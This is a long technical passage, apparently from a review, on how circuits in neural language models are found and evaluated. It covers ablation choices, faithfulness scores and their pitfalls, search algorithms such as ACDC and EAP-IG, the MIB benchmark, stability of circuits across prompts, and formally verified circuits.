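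The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for testing many candidates, divides the permitted error rate among them. To keep the total at 5 percent with 20 circuits, each must be tested at 0.25 percent. Shi and colleagues applied it to the edges in their minimality test. Their null hypothesis is that an edge matters, so the correction makes it harder to declare edges unnecessary and easier for the circuit to pass.

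Certified Interventional Fidelity, the method that Asiaee proposes, also deals with stopping early. The researcher first specifies the prompts, the interventions and a score between 0 and 1. With n results and a permitted error rate δ, a standard bound on the distance between the measured and true averages is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 results and an error rate of 5 percent, this is 0.043. But the bound is valid only if the researcher chose n in advance. To allow for checking after every result, Asiaee divides the error rate among all possible stopping points, giving the nth check a share of

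δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ even if the checks continue forever. At 1,000 results the bound is now 0.095, about twice as wide, but the researcher can stop at any time.

A second version gives tighter bounds by treating each possible average m as a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and chooses a stake λ before seeing each result y, which multiplies the money by 1 + λ(y − m). If m is the true average, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The researcher therefore rules out every m for which the money reaches 20 units. When results vary little, this method rules out wrong values quickly.

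Restoring the 13 heads of an IOI circuit recovered, on average, 0.972 of the gap between corrupted and clean prompts. The betting method needed 102 results to certify that the true average was at least 0.90, while the simpler bound needed 1,875. Asiaee also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, giving those results less weight so that the average still describes the original mix of interventions. In tests on an image classifier, updating the search after each batch of failures found weaknesses faster than a fixed search plan, but no faster overall than random sampling.

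The IOI results also show that a precise score can be weak evidence for a circuit. A circuit of only three Name Movers had a recovery of 0.964 and was certified at 0.90 after 110 results. Restoring the heads that deliver the answer is enough for high recovery, so the score barely distinguishes the end of the mechanism from the whole. The score is also capped at 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model's preference still gets a perfect score. No correction can account for candidates that a researcher tried but didn't report, though testing the final circuit once on fresh prompts would help.

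### Which errors each test can reveal

Researchers can use the same tests to check a reported transition. If removing a circuit does more damage at a later checkpoint, for example, the model may have come to rely on that circuit, or it may have become more fragile in general. Running the matched control at both checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations. A cross-task comparison would show whether the change is specific to the task.

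| Test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Missing inputs, or a wrong account of what a component responds to | Confusing properties that always occur together, and omissions that cancel out |
| Equivalence | A circuit that usually scores above or below the model | Large errors that are equally common in both directions |
| Independence | Parts of the mechanism left outside the circuit | Weak effects in a small sample |
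| Minimality | Edges that matter no more than random ones | Missing components |
| Worst-case search | Failures that an average hides | Failures on very rare prompts or on prompts unlike those sampled |
| Matched control | Damage that any similar set of components would cause | Components that matter equally for every task |
| Cross-task ablation | General-purpose components mistaken for a task's own mechanism | A wrong account of what the components compute |
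| Certified Interventional Fidelity | High scores due to chance, early stopping or declared selection | A score that measures the wrong thing |

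## Why a high faithfulness score can mislead

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between candidate circuits, and many search algorithms use them to decide which edges to keep. Both uses assume that a higher score means a better description of the model. But researchers measure faithfulness by running the circuit inside a model they have altered, and the score depends on how they altered it.

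### What the circuit receives from outside

When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the components inside it still run, but some of their inputs are replaced with zeros (zero ablation), averages (mean ablation) or values from another prompt, called the donor (resampling).

Suppose a component R in the circuit adds two signals, subtracts 6, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first signal comes from inside the circuit and is always 3. The second comes from a component B outside the circuit and is 2 on half of the prompts and 6 on the rest. In the intact model, R outputs 0 when B's signal is 2 and 3 when it is 6, so its average output is 1.5.

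| Replacement for B's signal | R's average output | Share of the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a random prompt | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Average value (4) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is the same in every row. Even the perfect score is misleading, because R gives the wrong output half the time with random donors, and the errors cancel in the average.

The choice of replacement values also determines what the circuit has to do. Averages and resampled values preserve whatever is the same on every prompt, while zeros remove it. For example, the correct answer to every IOI prompt is a name, so under mean ablation the circuit only has to choose the right one. Under zero ablation it also has to include the components that make the model output a name at all.

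*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes a case where the choice of ablation changed how well three search algorithms seemed to perform. The test model, built with Tracr, calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. The researchers who introduced ACDC counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right under zero ablation. But they ran the algorithms with resampling, which leaves the position signal intact and makes the edge unnecessary, so the algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and compared all three against the circuit that is correct under resampling. All three recovered it perfectly.

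### How far published scores move

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-evaluated the IOI circuit, which had scored 87 percent under mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. Ablating single edges instead gave substantially higher scores. When they kept the token positions, which is the version closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the median was well above 100 percent. Edge-level scores were lower in Makou and colleagues' copying task, so neither method always gives higher scores. On the IOI circuit, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Changing which positions they ablated also changed the score, and some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

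Smaller choices also affected the score, which rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages and was higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts.

Resampling can bias a test against a circuit, as it does for one in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which sport a famous player plays. The donor prompt always names a player of a different sport, so the signals from outside the circuit favour a wrong answer. Accuracy among the three possible sports was zero under resampling and far higher under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the original work, which aimed only to locate where recall happens. But a reader who didn't know the method would draw opposite conclusions about the circuit from the two scores.

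The faithfulness score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4.1/4.1, a perfect score of 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. With the second, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher, and on a few prompts it reached tens of thousands of percent.

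*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that such extreme values come from dividing by a very small number and don't indicate a major defect in the circuit. It favours dividing the totals, partly because search algorithms also add up their scores across prompts. This is a reasonable way to treat the outliers, but it lets errors on different prompts cancel, as in the example with R, so researchers should still report how much the circuit's error varies between prompts.

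### Scores above 1 and below 0

The usual normalised score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, partly because its denominator, the gap between the intact model and the baseline, can be tiny or even negative. In Rai and colleagues' transfer tests, 125 of 817 scores fell outside this range, with a low of −0.85 and a high of 2.49.

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, where no averaging hides the problem. They proposed a bounded score:

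D = 1 − min(|M − C| / |M − E|, 1)

Here M is the model's performance on the question, C is the circuit's, and E is the model's performance on a corrupted version of the question. D is 1 if C equals M, and 0 if C differs from M by at least as much as E does. The examples are multiple-choice questions about marketing, and performance is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

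| Question | Model (M) | Model, corrupted question (E) | Circuit (C) | Usual score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the corruption changes the model's performance by only 0.12, so the circuit's error of 0.14 produces a score above 2. The model does better on the corrupted version of question 2, which makes the denominator negative, so a circuit that performs worse than the model scores 1.32. A score above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit outperforms the model unless the denominator is positive.

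Bounding the score stops opposite errors from cancelling. Two circuits with usual scores of 0.2 and 1.8 average a perfect 1.0, but each has a bounded score of 0.2. Bounding doesn't solve the problem of small denominators, though. The circuit for question 1 still gets zero for an error not much larger than the one on question 2. Bounded scores also don't show whether a circuit undershoots or overshoots the model. With a baseline of zero, the IOI circuit undershoots and has a bounded score of 0.87. Without its two Negative Name Movers, it overshoots, with a usual score of 1.14, but its bounded score is almost the same, at 0.86.

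### When the worse circuit scores higher

A score can be too high or too low and still put circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness does. They used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronyms) and ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark whose models contain known circuits. They measured each circuit in two ways:

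- F, its faithfulness, is minus the average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's on 100 prompts. Values closer to zero are better. They calculated F under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
- Q, its held-out behaviour, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, with three donors for each. They always used resampling for Q. For greater-than, they counted any later year as right.

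In a pair of equally large circuits, let B be the one with the higher Q and W the other. Faithfulness *misranks* the pair if

Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B)

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.99 on each of ten prompts. The first circuit gives it 0.51 every time. It always favors the same answer as the model, so its Q is 100 percent, but its probabilities are far from the model's, so its F is −0.62. The second circuit gives the right answer 0.98 on nine prompts and 0.45 on the tenth, so its Q is 90 percent and its F is −0.08. The first circuit is B, the second is W, and the pair counts as misranked.

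Many researchers would still choose the second circuit, which almost matches the model on nine prompts out of ten. So a misranking is an error only if agreement on the answer is the right standard. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change can flip the answer when the top answers are nearly tied, so they also report how much Q a researcher would lose by choosing circuits by F.

The loss in Q varies widely. In one pair of edited IOI circuits under mean ablation, W's divergence from the model was 0.206 lower than the other circuit's, but its Q was also lower by 0.33 percentage points, or one answer out of 300 (100 prompts with three donors each). In a pair of acronym circuits under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a Q 66 percentage points lower.

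For the first experiment, the team made candidates by editing the known circuits, without using a search algorithm. They removed between one component and 75 percent of the circuit, and added the same number of components from outside. The percentages of candidate pairs that F misranked on the four published tasks were:

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
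| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

Zero ablation ranked the greater-than circuits no better than a coin toss, which would misrank about half of the pairs. The average loss in its misranked pairs was also large, at 25.5 points.

The second experiment used circuits returned by four search algorithms. Under resampling, F misranked 13.2 to 24.4 percent of the pairs on the published tasks, depending on the algorithm. Under zero ablation it misranked 38 to 44 percent. The resampling rates are higher than those for the edited circuits, probably because repeated runs of one algorithm return circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of 959 misrankings led to a loss of 5 points or more. A researcher choosing between the outputs of one algorithm under resampling will often pick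 the slightly worse circuit but rarely a much worse one.

Using another metric didn't help much. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0 percent of these pairs, probability difference 17.6 percent, and logit difference 16.4 percent. Across all three replacements, every metric ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

### The standard is also an intervention

The study's main weakness is that it measures Q, its standard for a better circuit, under resampling. F and Q therefore test the circuit under the same intervention when F also uses resampling, but not when F uses zeros. Some of the rise from 4.4 to 53.4 percent on greater-than may reflect this mismatch. If the team had measured Q under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

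No test of a circuit in isolation is neutral, because it has to alter the rest of the model. If the rest is left intact, the test just runs the whole model. Geng and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that faithfulness fails when measured against the model's behaviour. They restrict the claim to behaviour because a circuit could match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

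The InterpBench results are less open to this objection because the correct circuit is known. They show that zero ablation favours damaged circuits in at least one model. That model's built-in circuit agreed with it 99.9 percent of the time, but zero ablation still misranked 129 of 180 comparisons between the circuit and edited versions of it. The circuits with the higher faithfulness had a Q 61 points lower on average. Under resampling, only 2 of the 180 comparisons were wrong.

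### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call *context distortion*. Two circuits can respond differently to the replacement signals, and the one that copes better gets the higher score even if it reproduces the model less well. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search outputs. The misranking had to appear on both sets of prompts and cost at least 0.5 points of Q. They then proceeded as follows:

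1. Group the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
2. Pick a random 80 percent of the groups and give them the intact model's signals instead of the replacements. Leave both circuits unchanged.
3. Check whether F now favours B, and try up to ten random selections.
4. Repeat with 40, 20, 10 and 5 percent of the groups, choosing from within a selection that worked if there was one.
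5. Test every successful selection on the held-out prompts.

In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. At the 5 percent level, at least one did so in 60 cases, typically by restoring signals to a single component.

This confirms that the replacement signals affect which circuit scores higher, but it is less clear that context distortion caused the original errors. Each case allowed up to 50 attempts, and one success was enough. Restoring 80 percent of the groups removes most of the distortion, but it also removes much of the difference between either circuit and the full model. The team also ran no matched random controls, such as applying the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs and counting how often the order changed. If it changed almost as often, the 96 reversals would mainly show that close rankings are easy to disturb.

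### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to score every circuit under several interventions and publish all the results, which would help when comparing checkpoints. Suppose a component outside the circuit outputs 0 early in training and a constant 4 later, while a component inside the circuit learns to subtract the extra 4. The intact model behaves identically at both checkpoints. Zero ablation removes the 4 from the later checkpoint, but the circuit still subtracts it and may fail, so a researcher could wrongly report that the mechanism had broken down. Mean ablation would keep the 4, and the disagreement between the two scores would show that the apparent breakdown came from zero ablation.

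Miller and colleagues recommend first deciding what the circuit is supposed to do and then choosing the ablation to match, rather than looking for one correct method. They also recommend testing a circuit in the form in which it was proposed, so a circuit proposed as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges.

Makou and colleagues reported faithfulness, sufficiency, necessity and size for each of their 75 circuits, and compared each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit beat all of its random sets, but this is a weak test, as it was in Shi and colleagues' comparison with random circuits.

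Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) turned this approach into a software library, CircuitKIT, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The library runs six checks on a circuit with one command, and a seventh measures how much results vary with the circuit that the search returns. They built it this way because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, and most published code fixes that choice in advance. By their count, none of the six other libraries they compared supports more than two of the six checks. Having the checks in one place makes it harder to report only the most favorable result, but researchers still have to decide what to conclude when the results conflict.

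Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework with five dimensions, meant for interpretability methods of every kind.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between estimated and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which they have a meaningful effect |
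| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all tested behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much better they predict the model's behaviour with it |

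Under the framework, researchers should report all five dimensions, along with baselines and failures. They still have to choose an ablation, because the formulas for necessity and sufficiency don't specify the replacement values. The last dimension doesn't require an ablation, since a person can predict what the unmodified model will do on new prompts and then check. But such studies are slow and expensive, and a person can make useful predictions without having identified the right mechanism. Barez and colleagues also warn that pass marks may be arbitrary and that a method's results can depend on the task.

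Nobody seems to have shown that any of these remedies helps researchers draw fewer wrong conclusions. The closest evidence comes from Wu and Barez, who found ten circuits for each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 Small had a strong gender bias. Removing gender-related learned features found in the circuits with the highest bounded scores reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the circuits with the lowest. The circuits with high bounded scores were therefore more useful for reducing bias, but Wu and Barez didn't compare the bounded score with the usual one. Even with the highest-scoring circuits, the bias in probability fell only from about 0.54 to 0.48.

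Researchers could directly test whether a faithfulness score misleads people by using models whose circuits are known. They could give one group a single faithfulness score for each candidate circuit and another group a full set of checks, then count how often each group rejects the correct circuit.

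## Algorithms that search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by running one patching experiment after another, deciding each time where to look next. Much of this work is repetitive enough to automate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the patching. Later algorithms do the same job faster.

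### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC starts with the whole model as its circuit and works backwards from the output:

1. Take a component and pick one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts.
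4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the remaining edges, moving towards the input.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. The algorithm removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.22, an increase of only 0.02. It then keeps another edge because removing it would raise the divergence to 0.30, an increase of 0.08. The threshold applies to each removal separately, so small increases can add up. A hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.02 would raise it by 2 in total.

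The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it removes parts. Suppose a component outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. ACDC discards the first input it tests because removing it doesn't change the output. It then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer that works this way, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs. ACDC is therefore likely to miss redundant parts such as backup heads.

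### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) avoids this by using the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes as an activation changes slightly:

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric

Suppose an edge carries 0.8 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises by 4 for each unit the edge carries. The score is (0 − 0.8) × 4 = −3.2, a prediction that patching the edge will lower the logit difference by 3.2. Real edges carry vectors, so the method calculates this product for each entry and adds the results.

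The prediction is exact only if the metric changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the logit difference rises by 4 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. On a prompt where the edge carries an activation of 3, the gradient is 0, so EAP scores the edge 0, even though patching the activation to 0 would lower the logit difference by 4.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient along a path from the corrupted value to the clean one. At six evenly spaced points from 0.25 to 2.75, the gradient is 4 twice and 0 four times, an average of 4/3. The score is −3 × 4/3 = −4, which is correct. One version of EAP-IG moves the activations along the path, as in this example. Another moves the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, which changes every activation at once, so its scores are still approximate. Seth and colleagues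 made EAP-IG the recommended default in their library, *CircuitKIT* (2026).

### Learning a mask

*Edge pruning* turns the choice of edges into a training problem. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1 and carries a mixture:

z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the z values, to reduce

divergence from the full model + λ × number of edges kept

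If λ is 0.01, an edge has to reduce the divergence by more than 0.01 to be worth keeping. At the end, the program rounds every z to 0 or 1. This method adjusts all the edges together, so it can find combinations that ACDC would miss by testing edges in a fixed order. But the penalty on size still favours keeping only one of two redundant edges. Subnetwork Probing, an older method that learns a mask over components, also found only one input in Conmy and colleagues' test.

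The methods need very different amounts of compute. The table gives rough figures for 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small, which has about 32,000 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A backward pass, which computes gradients, counts as two forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes, approximately |
|---|---|
| Patching each edge separately, with a clean and a patched run | 6,400,000 |
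| ACDC | up to 3,200,000 |
| Edge pruning, with 1,000 training steps of 32 prompts | 128,000 |
| EAP-IG with five points on the path | 1,700 |
| EAP | 400 |

Faster methods can give worse circuits. Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on the copying task they used to study word frequency, keeping as many edges as ACDC had. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits had 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 percent for ACDC's. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to match ACDC's accuracy. The overlap between the two methods' circuits fell from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.28 in the largest. However, neither EAP nor EAP-IG showed a consistent advantage for a frequency band's own words, so the study's main conclusion doesn't depend on ACDC.

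### Checking ACDC against circuits found by hand

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours for which researchers had already published a circuit. For one of these, the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit. They covered all five of that circuit's types of component but made up only about a quarter of its 262 edges.

On IOI, one ACDC run found nine heads, all of them among Wang and colleagues' 26, but missed the Negative Name Movers. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC did not find these heads at any threshold, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, which registers a change in either direction, ACDC found them only at a very low threshold. That run kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

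To compare settings across many thresholds, the researchers calculated the area under a curve that plots correctly included edges against wrongly included ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Hand-found circuit | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own metric, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
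| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

With the settings in the first column, ACDC did better than Subnetwork Probing and a gradient method. With the settings in either of the other columns, it was close to chance on IOI. Someone studying a new behaviour would have no published circuit to use to check which settings worked.

The team also checked whether the algorithms would find circuits that don't exist. They shuffled a trained network's weights so that it could no longer do the task, then searched it for a subgraph that behaved like the original network. All the methods did better on the real network, but Subnetwork Probing and the gradient method also had some success on the shuffled one, especially when they replaced activations with zeros. A learned mask may therefore partly create the behaviour it is meant to find.

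### Grading against human circuits

These tests are somewhat circular. One reason to use an algorithm is to depend less on researchers' judgement, but the tests score the algorithm by how closely it agrees with that judgement. If it finds an important edge that the researchers missed, or leaves out a useless edge that they included, the tests count this as an error.

In the docstring task, ACDC found a head that the researchers who identified the circuit by hand had first left out and later added to improve performance. It also left out two heads from the published circuit that turned out to be irrelevant on the task's prompts. One ACDC circuit with 98 edges diverged less from the model (0.67) than the hand-found heads with all 464 of their connections (0.83). Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit with little effect, so some of the edges that ACDC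 "missed" there were probably unnecessary.

The people who built the algorithm also made choices that shaped the answer keys. Wang and colleagues described groups of heads, and Conmy and colleagues turned these into 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds. For the greater-than task, they left out many connections from early layers that would have made up more than half of the circuit.

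A deeper problem is that ACDC imitates what researchers do by hand. High agreement with their circuits is good evidence that it reproduces their procedure, but if patching on a certain kind of prompt gives misleading results by hand, it will do the same in ACDC. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their reference circuits are unreliable, but researchers still test new methods against them. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that its method, another way of learning a mask, recovers the IOI circuit better than older methods but does worse than ACDC on greater-than. Because the greater-than reference circuit is unreliable, the result on that task is weak evidence about which method is better.

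### Models with known circuits

Researchers can test circuit-finding algorithms on models whose circuits somebody designed. Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models, one that calculates the share of "x" characters (10 edges in its circuit) and one that reverses a list (15 edges). ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but it scored 0.68 and 0.20 when it replaced them with values from corrupted inputs. The 0.68 came from scoring against a reference circuit that Miller and colleagues later corrected.

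Tracr's models also have unusually few of the redundant or partly used components that make trained models hard to analyse. The models in InterpBench are more realistic, with weights that look more like those of an ordinary model. Their designers trained each transformer to follow a chosen circuit, penalising it whenever swapping an activation failed to have the effect it would have in that circuit. But these models are small, and an algorithm that does well on them may not do well on a language model with backup heads.

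### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, mostly avoids answer keys and scores circuits by what they do. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the benchmark and a competition based on it. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each pair of model and task, a method supplies nine circuits containing between 0.1 and 50 percent of the model. Plotting their faithfulness against their size gives a curve, which MIB summarises in two ways:

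- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better.

Suppose three circuits, each representing a third of the range of sizes, have faithfulness scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The CPR is their average, 1.0, and the CMD is their average distance from 1, (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33. If the scores were 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, the CPR would double to 2.0, but the CMD would rise to 1.0 because the circuits would behave much less like the model. Arad and colleagues therefore suggest using CPR to find components that help with a task and CMD to explain what the model does.

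The last full set of results is from November 2025. Three teams entered eight methods. The *hybrid ensemble* averages the scores from three versions of EAP with those from edge pruning. *Bootstrapped selection* recalculates EAP-IG scores on resampled data, drops edges whose scores keep changing sign, and then optimises the choice of edges. These are the results on three of the eleven pairs:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2: CMD / CPR | IOI, Qwen-2.5: CMD / CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5: CMD / CPR |
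|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Bootstrapped selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

A CPR of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85, so the two numbers in a cell must come from different circuits. A method can raise CPR by leaving out components that make the right answer less likely, but it may need to keep them to get a low CMD.

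Random circuits have a CMD of around 0.7, so all four methods are far better than chance. But many CMD scores are now so close to 0 that a difference of 0.01 means little, particularly on multiple choice, where the test set has only 50 questions. The newer methods also aren't always better. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, bootstrapped selection had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

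MIB also includes an InterpBench test with a known circuit, where the methods rank differently. A version of EAP that substitutes averages scored 0.78 at recovering the circuit, ahead of 0.71 for EAP-IG (inputs). On IOI in GPT-2, however, its CMD was 0.29, ten times that of EAP-IG (inputs). The two tests use different models, but the result adds to Geng and colleagues' evidence that ranking search outputs by faithfulness can put them in the wrong order.

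In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* compared two newer methods on MIB's public test data. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, and JuntaLearner, which accounts for interactions between components, did better on CMD. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR came from circuits with faithfulness above 1. JuntaLearner's developers ran the comparison, but their explanation of the CPR result is plausible given how CPR works. JuntaLearner's lead on CMD is more relevant to someone who wants to know how a model computes its answer.

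### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

A search usually returns one circuit without showing how much the result could have varied. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, so it should come with a measure of uncertainty.

When every edge of GPT-2 Small was patched exactly on each indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, the standard deviation of a typical edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean. With estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds a great deal of noise.

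Variation across prompts alone doesn't make the average scores unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10 percent of the mean. But a search has to set a cutoff, and when many edges have similar scores, small errors determine which ones are above it.

The team tested how much the circuits change by running EAP-IG on three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement) in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One of the three ways they varied the data was *bootstrap resampling*, which draws a new dataset from the original prompts, so some appear several times and others not at all.

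| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the original prompts, which gives the search less data. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

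Changing the settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, EAP-IG returned 28 edges when it summed scores across prompts and patched with averages, but 10 when it took the median score and patched with values from corrupted prompts. The sizes and the reported overlap of 0.086 imply that the two circuits share only three edges, yet their predictions differed from the model's almost equally often, on 19 and 20 percent of prompts. Li and Subramani also found very different circuits for the same task when they compared EAP-IG with RelP. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise instead, the circuits depended on how much noise they added.

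These results probably overstate how unstable a good circuit would be. On IOI, the Llama circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. It isn't surprising that a search gives different results each time when it fails to find a working circuit. A few differing edges also lower the overlap a lot when circuits are this small. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 0.56. The researchers note that overlap treats all edges as equally important, so the important edges could be stable while minor ones change. The looser core that Makou and colleagues found is some evidence for that.

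The advice on reporting is sound even so. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- repeat the search on bootstrap samples, and report the average overlap and how much the circuit's error varies
- justify their settings and test others, and disclose when a mechanism appears under only one of them
- vary the corruption, including its strength, instead of relying on one kind

The first of these would also give a baseline for judging the overlap between circuits from two checkpoints.

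### Circuits with guarantees

All these searches test a circuit on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit's output stays close to the model's for every input in a continuous region. Its method joins the model and the circuit into one network that takes a single input and gives both outputs. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then checks whether any input in the region could make the outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The search removes a component only if the verifier can rule this out.

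The regions are small. In the main experiments, each circuit had to work for three images of the same class and for every image whose pixels each differ from one of those three by at most a tiny amount (0.01 for handwritten digits). An ordinary search, which checked only the three images, took less than a second and found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons, but only 19 percent of them stayed within the tolerance across the whole region. The verified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, always stayed within the tolerance, and took about ten minutes each. When the limit was raised to 0.05, they grew to about 29 neurons, most of the network.

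A second guarantee is that the circuit stays within the tolerance when the rest of the model is replaced with any set of values that inputs in the region could produce. This is a much stronger check than scoring a circuit under two or three kinds of ablation. Only 33 to 63 percent of circuits found using zeros or averages as the replacement values met this standard, depending on the network.

Hadad and colleagues also study what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose a model's output is A + B − B, and the circuit contains all three terms. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a search that tests one component at a time keeps them all, even though removing both B terms together would change nothing. They proved that if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, a one-at-a-time search leaves no such removable group. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't meet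 this condition. In the IOI study, for example, the simpler circuit was closer to the model than the full one. Combining the two guarantees does meet the condition, provided the regions satisfy certain requirements.

None of this yet applies to language models. The networks process images and have between 8 and 72 units that the search can remove, and verification gets much harder as networks grow. The guarantee also depends on the tolerance. For digits, the correct class's score can differ by 2 between the circuit and the model, so the two could still choose different classes. Text also doesn't vary continuously as pixels do. A region around a prompt's embeddings would mostly contain points that correspond to no text, and it might exclude the same sentence with a different name.

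### Choices left to the researcher

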